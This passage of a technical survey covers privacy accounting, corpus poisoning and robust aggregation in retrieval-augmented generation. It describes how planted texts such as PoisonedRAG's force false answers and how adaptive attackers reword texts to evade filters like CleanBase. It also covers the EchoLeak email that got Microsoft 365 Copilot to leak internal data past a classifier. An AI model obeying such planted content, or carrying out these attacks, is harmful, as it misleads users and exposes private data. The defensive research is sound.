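Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of privacy accounting in RAG, shows that this formula never improves on the simple sum when each answer has an ε of ln 2 (about 0.69) or more. Even the best possible calculation only reduces the total for 100 answers at ε = 2 from 200 to 199.6. Methods that protect the whole answer often use an ε of 5 to 10 for each one, so they need another way to limit the total.

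### A separate budget for each document

Most questions concern only a few documents. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, use this to charge documents instead of questions. Their basic method works as follows:

1. Every document starts with a budget of M · ε_q, enough for M questions.
2. For each question, the system finds the documents that pass a fixed relevance threshold and still have enough budget.
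3. It charges ε_q to all of them, including any that the top-k then leaves out.
4. It writes a private answer from the top-k.
5. It retires a document, meaning that it stops retrieving it, when the remaining budget can't cover another question.

The system can use each document for at most M questions, and each use adds at most ε_q to that document's privacy loss. The document's total loss therefore can't exceed M · ε_q, however many questions people ask. In the main tests, the system could use each document for only one question (M = 1).

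Wu and colleagues tested sets of 100 to 400 questions on three small language models. With a total ε of about 10, their methods beat the same models without retrieval in most cases. Counting every question against the whole corpus's privacy budget required an ε above 1,000 for comparable accuracy. The tests show that private retrieval can help, but not that it matches ordinary retrieval.

They also tried the membership attack from *Riddle Me This!*, asking 30 questions about each target document. They measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that the attacker scores a document in the corpus higher than one outside it. The AUC fell from about 0.6 to about 0.5, which is no better than random guessing.

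Documents that people need often, such as a popular travel policy, become unavailable sooner. If a document passes the threshold for a share p of independent questions and M is 1, it is still available at question t with probability (1 − p)^(t−1). Zhang calculates a half-life of about 70 questions for p = 0.01 and fewer than three for p = 0.25.

Wu and colleagues reduce the waste with a second method that uses a small amount of the privacy budget to set a new threshold for each question. On linked questions about the same subjects, the share of retrieved documents in the true top 50 rose from 17.6% to 40.7%. Raising M to 5 also improves retrieval but multiplies the total ε by five.

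Retirement also conflicts with query isolation. If finance asks a hundred questions about a shared document, engineering may no longer be able to use it, and a hostile user could retire documents on purpose. Wu and colleagues suggest adding earlier answers to the corpus, which uses no extra privacy budget because those answers are already private. The system would still have to check who may read each answer, as with a semantic cache.

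### Answers that depend on one document

Differential privacy limits the influence of any single document, so it works badly when only one document contains the answer. For example, the method in *Private-RAG* retrieves 30 to 50 documents, splits them into groups and has the model propose the next word from each group. If enough groups yield the word the model would choose without retrieval, the system keeps that word. Otherwise it draws a word at random, with words proposed from more groups more likely to be drawn.

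If only the travel policy contains the figure €140, that figure gets one vote. Even at the largest budget per word Wu and colleagues tried, one vote makes a word only about 1.65 times as likely as a word with none, which is almost no help when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words. Grislain (2024), in *RAG with Differential Privacy*, likewise found that private RAG works best when enough documents contribute to the answer.

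The method therefore works better for a question about the common causes of pump failure across 500 service reports than for one about the hotel limit in Lyon. The travel policy isn't secret from staff, so the company can keep it in an ordinary index and use privacy budgets only for personnel files or patient records.

### Several accounts and one attacker

Burnat shows that a privacy budget for each account understates the leakage when one person controls several accounts that can search the same index. The argument concerns systems that add fresh Gaussian (normally distributed) noise to the scores for every question.

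1. Each account may ask n questions within a total budget of ε_acc. The provider sets the noise so that each question costs ε_q = ε_acc/√(2n ln(1/δ_acc)). With ε_acc = 1, δ_acc = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 questions, that is about 0.0019.
2. The noise doesn't depend on which account asks. If k accounts pool their results, they learn as much as one analyst who asks kn questions.
3. Advanced composition over kn questions gives √(2kn ln(1/δ_acc)) · ε_q. Substituting ε_q cancels n and leaves √k · ε_acc, plus a smaller term proportional to k · ε_acc²/ln(1/δ_acc).

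The table below shows the results for ε_acc = 1 and δ_acc = 10⁻⁶. The third column adds the smaller term from the tighter of Burnat's two calculations, and the last column uses only the main term.

| Accounts | Main term, √k · ε_acc | With the smaller term | Highest certainty from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 73% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.34 | 96% |
| 50 | 7.07 | 7.98 | 99.9% |

The allowance δ grows too, from one in a million to about eleven in a million for ten accounts.

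In the matching attack, every account repeats the same question and the attacker averages the noisy scores. The mean of kn scores has a standard deviation of σ/√(kn), so using a hundred times as many accounts reduces the noise in the mean by a factor of ten.

The square root depends on the many small privacy losses in the first step. If a provider promises only a total ε for each account, without accounting for each question, the safe assumption is a combined ε of k · ε_acc, or 10 for ten accounts with ε_acc = 1. Other tenants' accounts add nothing unless the permission check fails and lets them search the victim's index.

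### How much the attack gains in practice

Burnat first gave the attacker direct access to the noisy scores, with up to 20 accounts and 10,000 questions per account. At ε_acc = 4, the AUC rose from 0.531 with one account to 0.638 with 20. The advantage over guessing grew by a factor of about 4.5, or √20, which matches the theoretical prediction that it grows with the square root of the number of accounts.

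Users usually see the retrieved documents but not their similarity scores. In a small test with 50 background documents, the attacker saw only which five documents the system returned, yet extra accounts raised the AUC from 0.598 to 0.814 at ε_acc = 16. With a million passages and the same budget, the AUC rose only from 0.500 to 0.539. In a large index, then, this attack stayed far below the theorem's upper bound. Hiding similarity scores is therefore an easy and worthwhile precaution, though other attacks may do better.

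### Auditing the promised budget

Customers can't see whether a provider adds the noise it promises. Burnat proposes an audit that checks this without revealing the documents:

1. *Commitment.* Before the audit period, the provider publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the embedding model, the index, the secret seed for the noise and the privacy policy. The policy includes k_max, the largest number of colluding accounts that the guarantee covers.
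2. *Proof for each question.* The provider proves that it used the committed index and seed, added the noise before selecting the top-k and stayed within the tenant's data. It records the proof in an append-only ledger and gives the user a signed receipt.
3. *Search for collusion.* An agreed program looks for groups of accounts with similar questions.
4. *Verification.* An outside auditor checks the records and receipts. If they pass, the auditor reports an ε calculated from k_max.

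The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they confirm a statement without revealing the data behind it. The seed must stay secret even from the auditor, who could otherwise reconstruct the noise and subtract it.

The guarantee assumes that no more than k_max accounts collude, that every question gets independent noise, that the embedding model stays fixed and that at least one honest user submits receipts. The limit on collusion is the weakest assumption. In a simulation with 30 accounts, the search for collusion found every group of 2 to 20 accounts that asked near-identical questions, with false alarms in 4% of trials. Attackers who vary their questions enough can evade the search. A provider can also declare k_max = 1 and pass, so customers should check the declared k_max before they look at the verdict.

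Another obstacle is the time needed to produce proofs, which Burnat estimates at about nine seconds each for an index of 100,000 documents. Checking a random sample of 1,400 proofs takes about 11 seconds and almost certainly reveals a fault that affects at least 1% of records, but it can miss rarer faults. Sampling reduces only the auditor's work, because the provider still has to produce a proof for every question.

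### Where to keep the budget

A provider that wants to keep the per-account design can divide the target by √k_max. To hold the main term at ε = 1 for up to 50 accounts, each account gets about 0.14, which requires about seven times as much noise for everyone, including honest users. The provider can use a smaller k_max if it makes accounts harder to open. If an account costs an attacker $10, getting ten times the leakage takes 100 accounts and costs $1,000. Ordinary quotas give less protection, since ten accounts can take ten times as many chunks.

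A better option is to keep one shared ledger for each tenant or document and count every account's queries against it. The per-document guarantee in *Private-RAG* covers the whole stream of questions, whoever asks them, so opening more accounts doesn't raise its ε. The ledger has to stay private, like the record behind a chunk quota.

The ledger also needs to track privacy loss across audit periods. Burnat's analysis resets the budget in each period. If the corpus stays the same, one account accumulates as much privacy loss over twelve monthly periods as twelve accounts do in one, or about 3.5 times the monthly ε.

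A system can instead use the privacy budget once, to generate a synthetic corpus that imitates the private one. As Zhang explains, it can then answer any number of questions from any number of accounts without using more of the budget, provided it never reads the originals again. But its answers will lack any facts missing from the synthetic corpus. When Wu and colleagues tried one such method, it often did worse than no retrieval even at ε = 200, probably because it imitated the general character of the documents without preserving their facts.

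### What a value of ε means

An ε of 10 is a weak formal guarantee. Zhang found no justification based on real deployments in the papers that use this value, and concludes that it reflects the point at which the methods become useful. The guarantee usually covers one document rather than all of a person's records, so for a patient with 20 records, the general bound rises from 10 to 200.

Measured leakage can be much lower than the formal limit allows. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) reports a repeated-query attack on Enron emails that extracted 13 items from an unprotected system. When the system used a voting method like the one in *Private-RAG*, the attack extracted none at ε = 10 and two at ε = 20. But a stricter limit can reduce accuracy. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 3.31 without retrieval and 2.96 at ε = 10. At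 ε = 1 it rose to 42.17, far worse than without retrieval.

Such tests cover only particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker may do better. Only 11 of the 118 defence studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed let the attacker adapt over several questions.

### Protecting the generated text

Burnat's theorem and audit cover which documents the system retrieves, but not the answer, which the model writes after reading those documents again. A provider could therefore pass the audit even if its model copied a disciplinary file word for word into an answer.

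*Private-RAG* uses voting to extend the privacy guarantee to the answer. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, 2026) uses keywords instead. Its system drafts several responses from the retrieved documents, privately selects the most frequent words and gives only those words to the model for the final answer. According to Zhang, this method starts to outperform a model without retrieval at an ε of about 2 per answer, while an earlier voting method mostly needed 10 or more.

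Both approaches make it hard to show sources. The system can't display Ms Martin's file if it isn't in the corpus, so the definition allows the system to display it with a probability of at most δ when it is there. Zhang points out that this holds for any ε. A link to the original file therefore breaks the guarantee, even if the answer beside it is private. So does an automatic check that compares the answer with the original passages and then changes what the user sees, unless that check has its own privacy budget.

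## Checking documents before they enter the corpus

Permissions, quotas and privacy budgets control what leaves the corpus. They do nothing about what goes in, and a false pressure rating in a supplier's data sheet can mislead an engineer who has every right to read it. Companies often call the remedy "source validation", a phrase that runs together three separate questions:

- *Origin*: does the document really come from the stated source?
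- *Integrity*: has anyone altered it since?
- *Reliability*: is that source right about this subject?

A digital signature deals with origin and integrity. The supplier's software computes a hash of the file, which any change to the file would alter, and signs it with a private key that only the supplier holds. The manufacturer recomputes the hash and checks the signature against the supplier's public key:

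Verify(public key, H(document), signature) = valid

A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed exactly this file. The part may still burst at the stated pressure, because the supplier may have exaggerated the figure or made an honest mistake. The meta-model by Nouyep and colleagues treats a verified signature as removing the weakness behind a false data sheet, which is true if an impostor sent the sheet but not if the supplier did. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), a study of poisoning filters, leaves well-written falsehoods from legitimate sources out of its threat model.

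A source's reliability also varies by subject. For example, a valve maker is a good source for the dimensions of its own valves but a poor one for a competitor's failure rates.

### How few documents an attacker needs

The best-known measurements come from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025). For each collection, the researchers took 100 questions, chose a false answer to each and planted five short texts per question. They designed each text to rank among the top five results for its question and to make the language model give the false answer even if no other text was retrieved. In the version below, the attacker could add texts but had no access to the existing corpus, the search model or the language model (Google's PaLM 2).

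| Corpus | Texts in the corpus | Questions answered as the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% |
| English Wikipedia | 21 million | 94–100% |

A larger corpus gave no protection, because a planted text competes only with the passages closest to the question it targets. The attack is also hard to notice in ordinary use. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attack did not target, the planted texts were retrieved for 0.3% of them and changed none of the answers.

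Later results vary more. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on six collections. It succeeded between 10% and 97% of the time, with an average of 53%. Planted texts made up roughly 80% to 100% of the retrieved passages in every collection, so the difference arose after retrieval. The attack succeeded least often on a collection of debating arguments and a collection of claims to verify. A short false fact is probably easier to plant than a false argument.

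Attackers can also succeed with fewer texts. On a collection of financial questions, cutting the number of texts from five to two lowered the success rate from 42% to 29%. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses only one text per question but still outperformed earlier attacks in the paper's tests. According to Kumar and Sahaym, this attack presents the false answer as a correction based on the latest data, so it reads like an honest update.

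These figures come from older or smaller models. Zou and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and the largest model Jin and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters. Today's strongest models may resist some of these texts. For example, a model can reject one of Zou and colleagues' false answers, that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, because its training data covers the subject. That data doesn't include the pressure rating of a new valve, so private corpora may stay vulnerable even as models improve.

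### EchoLeak: an inbox as an upload portal

Documents can enter the corpus through an email inbox as well as the supplier portal. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, uses a company's emails, files and chats to answer questions. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* a flaw through which an outsider could make it leak internal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. The United Nations University article *the silent threat lurking in microsoft 365 copilot* explains that the untrusted email could manipulate the assistant into accessing data that only insiders may see.

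The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, published on 11 June 2025. Aim Security, the firm that named it, gave its severity as 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed the flaw, told customers they didn't need to do anything further, and said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

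Validating the source would not have helped much, since the email could have been a genuine, unaltered message from an outside sender. The attack also evaded Microsoft's existing classifier for hidden instructions. A company cannot have a person approve every incoming email before the assistant reads it. A more practical rule is to keep outside mail in a separate index with a low trust label, search it only when the user asks about their mail, and never let its text trigger an action.

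### From upload to index

A company has time for a proper procedure when documents arrive more slowly than email. For example, a supplier might upload a data sheet for a new valve.

The intake software accepts files only through an allowlist of connectors, the programs that copy documents from a named source such as the supplier portal or the policy folder. The allowlist doesn't ensure that documents are trustworthy if anyone can edit the source. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, and a connector to Wikipedia would copy the altered pages too.

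The portal then takes the author's identity from the login and ignores the name typed on the sheet. Kumar and Sahaym assume that an attacker controls all of a document's self-declared metadata, so they exclude it from their detector's scores.

Next, the software hashes the file and verifies the signature. The company stores the hash so it can later detect changes to its own copy. But hashes are almost useless for finding planted text. When Zou and colleagues deleted all texts with identical hashes, the attack succeeded exactly as often as before, because the planted texts differed from each other.

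A metadata check then blocks any file that lacks an owner, a version, a date or a list of permitted readers. The company, not the supplier, should decide who may read the file and on which subjects to accept its source.

Hidden text needs its own test, because the software that loads a file can read text that a person can't see on the page. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a toolkit built to hide text when files are loaded. One defence is to extract the text twice, once from the file's code and once by running character recognition on an image of the page. Words that appear only in the first version are suspicious. A hostile instruction in plain view passes this test, so a content scanner also looks for text addressed to a model instead of a reader.

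Files that raise doubts go into quarantine, a store that the search can't reach. Deleting them immediately would be a mistake, because many are harmless and the others are evidence. A reviewer then checks whether each file is reliable, for example by comparing a stated pressure with a test certificate. This takes an engineer's time, so the company might require it only for figures that could cause injury or a large loss if wrong.

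When a file passes, the software attaches its provenance record to every chunk. For the valve, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Document and version | Valve data sheet DS-204, version 3 | Supplier, confirmed by an engineer |
| Source and connector | Valve supplier, through the supplier portal | Intake software |
| Uploaded by | Supplier account 17, two-step login | Portal |
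| Received | 3 November 2026, 09:14 | Intake software |
| File hash | 7c1e…94ab | Intake software |
| Signature | Valid, key registered in January 2026 | Intake software |
| Accepted subjects | This supplier's own valves | Purchasing department |
| Permitted readers | Engineering | Company access policy |
| Scans | No hidden text, no instructions found | Intake software |
| Review | Pressure rating matches the test certificate | Named engineer, 4 November |
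| Chunk | 3 of 8, with its own hash | Intake software |

The supplier signs the whole file, but the model reads only a chunk of it, so the chunk needs its own hash. With the file's hash and the chunk's hash, an auditor can extract the text from the signed file again and confirm that the chunk matches.

Each check stops a different kind of bad document:

| Bad document | Check that should stop it | How a similar document could still pass |
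|---|---|---|
| Sheet emailed by a stranger posing as the supplier | Approved connector and login | The stranger steals the supplier's password |
| Genuine sheet that somebody changed in transit | Signature | The attacker also has the signing key |
| Sheet with no version or date | Required metadata | The metadata is complete but false |
| Sheet with an invisible instruction to the model | Comparison of extracted and visible text | The instruction is in plain view |
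| Valve sheet that also "corrects" the company's hotel limit | Accepted subjects | The false claim concerns the supplier's own valves |
| Five similar sheets with the same false rating | Similarity filter | The attacker plants only one or two |
| Signed sheet in which the supplier exaggerates the rating | Engineer's review | The test certificate is false too |

Researchers have paid little attention to checking documents before they enter the corpus. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack studies start with the corpus, but only 4 of 56 defence studies act mainly there. Of those four, D-RAG decentralises provenance records, Proof-Carrying Answers links provenance records cryptographically to the final answer, and the other two trace bad answers after they occur.

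### What automatic filters can detect

Reviewing a large archive by hand is impractical, so developers have tried to detect planted text with filters that measure how predictable a text is, how unusual its embedding is, or how closely it resembles other documents.

Perplexity measures predictability. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. Garbled text scores high, and so, unfortunately, does a table of part numbers. Kumar and Sahaym set a threshold that 99% of clean documents would pass. It missed every one of the PoisonedRAG texts for Natural Questions, since a language model had written them in fluent English. The same filter missed only 6% of planted texts that Kumar and Sahaym generated from a template for a medical corpus. They then padded those texts with ordinary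 medical prose, and the filter stopped working there too.

Outlier filters compare a document's embedding x with those of clean documents. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where μ is the average embedding and Σ describes how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. A small shift counts for a lot in a direction where clean documents hardly vary. One filter of this family, DRS, should have wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents in the tests by Kumar and Sahaym, but it flagged 10%. A related measure that Liu and colleagues list is hubness, meaning how often a text appears among the closest matches to unrelated queries. It suits attacks that try to appear everywhere. A false valve sheet written like all the other valve sheets, and aimed at one question, is neither an outlier nor a hub.

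*CleanBase* compares documents with each other. Attackers often plant several texts for the same question, and those texts tend to be alike. The filter works in three steps:

1. It links each document to the ten documents most similar to it.
2. It keeps only links whose similarity exceeds τ = μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the links' similarities.
3. It flags every group of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

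Jin and colleagues compared it with PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, and DataSentinel, a research detector, both of which examine one document at a time. The figures are averages over the six collections.

| Filter | Clean documents wrongly flagged | Planted texts with open instructions missed | PoisonedRAG texts missed, search model unknown to the attacker | PoisonedRAG texts missed, search model known |
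|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 0–0.1% | 35.6% | 44.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 19–70% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 0–2% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

The scanners do badly on PoisonedRAG because it plants false facts, which contain no command to detect. The CleanBase filter reduced the standard attack's success rate from 53% to 8%. It checked 57,638 financial documents in one minute, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel took more than ten hours.

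### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker can exploit CleanBase's third step by planting only one or two texts. These can't form a group of three, so the filter never flags them as a group. In tests with one or two texts, it didn't reduce the attack's success at all.

Attackers can also keep all five texts and make them less alike. If a pair of planted texts exceeds the threshold with probability p, the main term in the paper's upper bound on missed texts is 1 − p³, because all three links in a group must survive. The bound is 27% for p = 0.9 and 88% for p = 0.5. Jin and colleagues tested this approach with two kinds of adaptive attacker:

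- One knew how the filter worked but not its settings, and had a language model reword the texts. The filter missed 20% of them, and the attack succeeded for 20% of questions, compared with 47% without the filter.
- The other knew everything, including the embedding models, and optimised the texts to match the question but not each other. The filter missed 96% on average and 100% on three collections. The attack succeeded for 37% of questions, against 39% without the filter.

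With no defence in place, the texts optimised to evade the filter succeeded less often than the ordinary attack texts, 39% against 49%. The filter is therefore a modest defence against a fully informed attacker, lowering the success rate by ten points.

Keeping the filter's embedding model secret would make that second attack harder, but the secret model would need testing to confirm that it also detects ordinary attacks. When Jin and colleagues switched the filter to a different embedding model, ANCE, the filter missed 93% of the standard PoisonedRAG texts in Natural Questions.

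### Why published detection rates look too good

Many filters may detect quirks of the test material rather than poisoning itself. PoisonedRAG's software begins each planted text with the target question, word for word. Kumar and Sahaym deleted that question and changed nothing else. The search still retrieved 93% of the texts, but the share missed by RAGuard, a filter that screens passages after retrieval, rose from 19% to 76%. The repeated question probably helps CleanBase too, since five texts that open with the same sentence will resemble each other.

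Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published evaluations of filters for planted texts. In at least 8, the planted texts contained the question, which made them easier to detect, and in 5 they had another telltale feature, such as repetition or length. In one data set, the clean passages were all 100 words long and the planted ones were 119 to 162, so counting words separated them almost perfectly. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report how many clean documents the filter flagged at the setting its developers would use.

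That omission matters because planted documents are rare. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 documents contains five planted ones, and a filter has CleanBase's average error rates. The filter would flag about 1,900 clean documents and probably all or nearly all of the planted ones, so only about one flagged document in 400 would be planted. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each would need more than 60 hours to check them all.

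Automatic deletion would save that time, but it also removes good documents. Jin and colleagues found that it hardly affected ordinary questions, because other documents in the large public collections held the same facts. When they wrote questions about documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged, the share of needed documents retrieved fell with CleanBase from 94% to 85%, and from 100% to 78% on scientific papers. In a company archive, fewer documents repeat the same facts, but more share the same wording. Data sheets for ten sizes of the same valve could easily form a group, even though each holds a rating found nowhere else. These filters are therefore better for choosing which documents to quarantine than which to delete.

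Success rates can also mislead because a defence can introduce the attacker's answer on questions where the undefended system avoided it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) counts these questions separately from those where the defence prevents the attacker's answer. In some settings, defences prevented the attacker's answer on some questions but did not reduce the total number on which it appeared. A filter could introduce the attacker's answer by removing a genuine passage and leaving a planted one.

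None of the filters reliably detects a single, well-written false document, so any document that passes intake still needs to be checked against other sources at query time.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Sooner or later an engineer will report a wrong pressure rating. If the log records which chunks entered the prompt, the company has five suspects instead of 100,000. A simple test is to ask the question again without one of them:

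y₋ᵢ = G(q, D_q \ {dᵢ})

If removing a chunk makes the false rating disappear, that chunk contributed to it. This test takes one model call per chunk, and it fails when an attacker has planted five similar texts, because the remaining four produce the same answer. Giving the model each chunk alone solves that problem, since a PoisonedRAG text should produce the false answer by itself. But a planted text may work only together with a genuine one, so the company needs to run both tests.

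Researchers have built more refined tools. Xu and colleagues describe RAGForensics, which traces a malicious answer to the responsible passages, and another method that scores each passage's responsibility using signals from the retrieval and the response. Liu and colleagues list one that locates planted text down to the character. Results for such tools may have the same problem as those for the filters. In the data for RAGOrigin, a tracing system, Kumar and Sahaym found the target question in all 500 planted texts and in none of the 9,500 clean ones.

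Once the company has found the chunk, it can use the provenance record to trace the original file, its other chunks and everything else from the same account. It should quarantine all of these, together with cached answers, summaries and memories based on them, but it has to pause the connector first. Otherwise the next synchronisation may copy the file back from the portal, and blocking the file's hash won't stop a version with one comma changed.

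When an operator deletes a chunk, many vector databases only mark its embedding as deleted. Liu and colleagues report a study in which attackers could still reconstruct text from such embeddings until the operator rebuilt the index. This matters most when the deleted document is a confidential file that someone uploaded by mistake.

Kumar and Sahaym note that an attacker may try to get harmless documents blocked or honest sources distrusted. For instance, a supplier could report a competitor's accurate data sheet as false. The suspension should therefore be easy to reverse, and an engineer should check the disputed rating before the company permanently removes the file.

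## Weighing sources against each other at the time of the question

A single well-written false data sheet can pass every intake check, and a system that searches the open web has no intake stage. The system can still compare the retrieved passages when it answers, but this helps only if some of them are genuine. In a test of about 500 documents in *CiteShade* (2026), planted texts written by a language model reached the top five for 97% of questions, but the correct evidence still had a median rank of one. An attack like PoisonedRAG, with five texts per question, can fill the top five, so the system has to retrieve more passages than an attacker is likely to plant.

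### Answering from each passage separately

An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the passages at once, so one hostile passage can change how the model uses the others. In isolate-then-aggregate methods, the model answers from each passage separately and software combines the answers. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced the first such method with a mathematical guarantee, called RobustRAG. For short answers it works as follows:

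1. The model answers the question once from each passage, or replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a keyword within an answer adds nothing.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches μ = min(αn, β), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The default settings are α = 0.2 and β = 3.
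4. The model writes the final answer from these keywords, without seeing the passages.

With ten answers the threshold is two, so one planted passage can't add a keyword by itself. With five answers or fewer the threshold is at most one, and the planted keyword meets it. This matters for a company archive, where perhaps only two or three documents mention a valve's pressure rating. Raising α would help, but it also removes more correct keywords.

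A second version suits longer texts. The model predicts the next token from each passage separately, and software adds up each token's probabilities, so no passage can add more than 1 to any token's total. If the leading token isn't far enough ahead of the runner-up, the system can use the token the model would have predicted without retrieval.

### One planted passage, then six

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a simple majority vote. Suppose an engineer asks for a valve's maximum pressure and the search returns ten genuine passages. Eight give the correct figure of 16 bar, one gives 10 bar because it describes another valve, and one doesn't answer. An attacker then plants passages that say 25 bar, and each one pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage out of the top ten. The votes might change like this:

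| Planted passages | Votes for 16 bar | Votes for 10 bar | Votes for 25 bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Correct, guaranteed |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 | Correct, guaranteed |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | False |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | False |

The guarantee follows from the lead among the genuine passages that remain. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for their two most common answers and k′ is the number of planted passages, the first answer wins whatever the planted passages say, provided that

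v₁ − v₂ > k′

With one planted passage, the lead is six votes, and the attacker can reduce it by only one. Six planted passages leave only four genuine ones, which lose even if they all agree. Voting can also fail with fewer planted passages. If only two genuine passages mention the rating, two planted ones produce a tie and three win.

### What the certificate promises

A certificate gives the lowest score that an answer to a particular question can get, whatever up to k′ planted passages contain and wherever they rank. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. For a question with correct answer a,

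τ = min M(r, a) over all r in R

where R is the set of answers that an attack could produce, and M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which τ = 1. Xiang and colleagues measured it on sets of 100 questions, with ten passages from Google Search and one planted passage. These are the results for the model Llama 2 7B, with the keyword method for short answers:

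| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

On the short RealtimeQA questions, RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer 34% correctly whatever single passage an attacker planted. The rest had no such guarantee, but it answered many of them correctly under real attacks. When Xiang and colleagues used PoisonedRAG's method, RobustRAG answered 64% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 11%, while ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer to 76%.

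The test for short answers is lenient. An answer counts as correct if the right figure appears anywhere in it, so "either 16 or 25 bar" would pass. Computing a certificate also requires the correct answer and the genuine passages, so developers can compute one for test questions, but the system can't attach one to an engineer's live question.

For ten passages, the keyword method makes ten short model calls, which can run in parallel, and then one final call. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as for ordinary RAG. Grouping passages in threes reduces the number of calls and can improve ordinary accuracy, but it lowers certified accuracy because one planted passage then affects a larger share of the votes.

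### Removing outliers before the model answers

Newer methods save model calls by first removing passages that disagree with the majority. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, use a separate, smaller model that reads the question alone and then together with each passage. The change in its internal values is

δᵢ = h(q, pᵢ) − h(q)

where h gives the internal values, q is the question and pᵢ the passage. Subtracting the average change removes most of what the passages share, which is mainly their topic. The system then finds the geometric median, a central point that a minority of extreme values can't move far. It passes on at most half the passages, choosing those closest to this centre and to their nearest neighbours.

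Quan and colleagues compared several defences on Natural Questions. They used Llama 3.1 8B and planted one of ten passages with PoisonedRAG's method. TrustRAG, a defence from 2025, also compares the passages with what the model already knows.

| Method | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 78% | 56% | 38% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 6% |
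| TrustRAG | 81% | 80% | 9% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 68% | 3% |

RAGSentinel took about one second per question, compared with half a second for ordinary RAG and three seconds for RobustRAG. TrustRAG gave the most correct answers, probably because Natural Questions covers public facts that the model may already know. That advantage would disappear for questions about a new valve. Liu and colleagues found that most evaluations of RAG defences use general question sets such as Natural Questions, so the published figures may not apply to private archives.

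RAGSentinel is also guaranteed to remove every planted passage if planted passages make up less than half of the results, the genuine passages lie close together and the planted ones lie far enough from them. Nobody can check the last two conditions for a live question. In practice, the method weakened before planted passages were a majority, and when four of ten were planted, the attacker's answer was more common than the correct one. Attackers who knew the whole method did only slightly better than ordinary ones, but they couldn't query the smaller model. The default smaller model is publicly available, so a real attacker might guess which one a company uses.

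Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare groups of passages instead. They form every possible group of n passages from the K retrieved and choose the group at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups. If ε passages are planted, most groups are clean when

C(K − ε, n) > ½ · C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. The main tests used K = 8 and n = 3, which gives 56 groups. One planted passage leaves 35 clean groups, but two leave only 20, so the condition allows just one planted passage in eight.

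The certificate limits how far an attack can move the embedding of the selected text. It doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and the limits are loose. Under attack, the limits averaged 0.84 to 2.34 radians (about 48 to 134 degrees), depending on the model and the questions. Two embeddings 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero.

With the model Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, Tan and colleagues' method reduced the attacker's answers to 1%, compared with 9% for RobustRAG. But RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack, 66% compared with 62%. The main advantage of Tan and colleagues' method was speed, at about 6 seconds per question compared with 27 for RobustRAG.

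### Scoring sources by track record or agreement

Equal votes treat a certified test report and an anonymous forum post alike. A company can instead score each source by its past accuracy. If engineers have checked m of a supplier's statements and found c correct, a simple estimate of its reliability is

r = (c + 1)/(m + 2)

The added numbers give a new supplier a neutral score of 0.5. A supplier with 18 correct statements out of 20 scores 0.86, and one with 12 out of 20 scores 0.59. If a question has two possible answers and suppliers make errors independently, the best weight for each vote is ln(r/(1 − r)), where r is the supplier's score. The first supplier's vote has a weight of 1.85 and the second's has 0.37, so the first slightly outweighs five suppliers like the second. A new supplier's vote has no weight until engineers have checked some of its statements.

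The same score can enter the ranking:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) + λr

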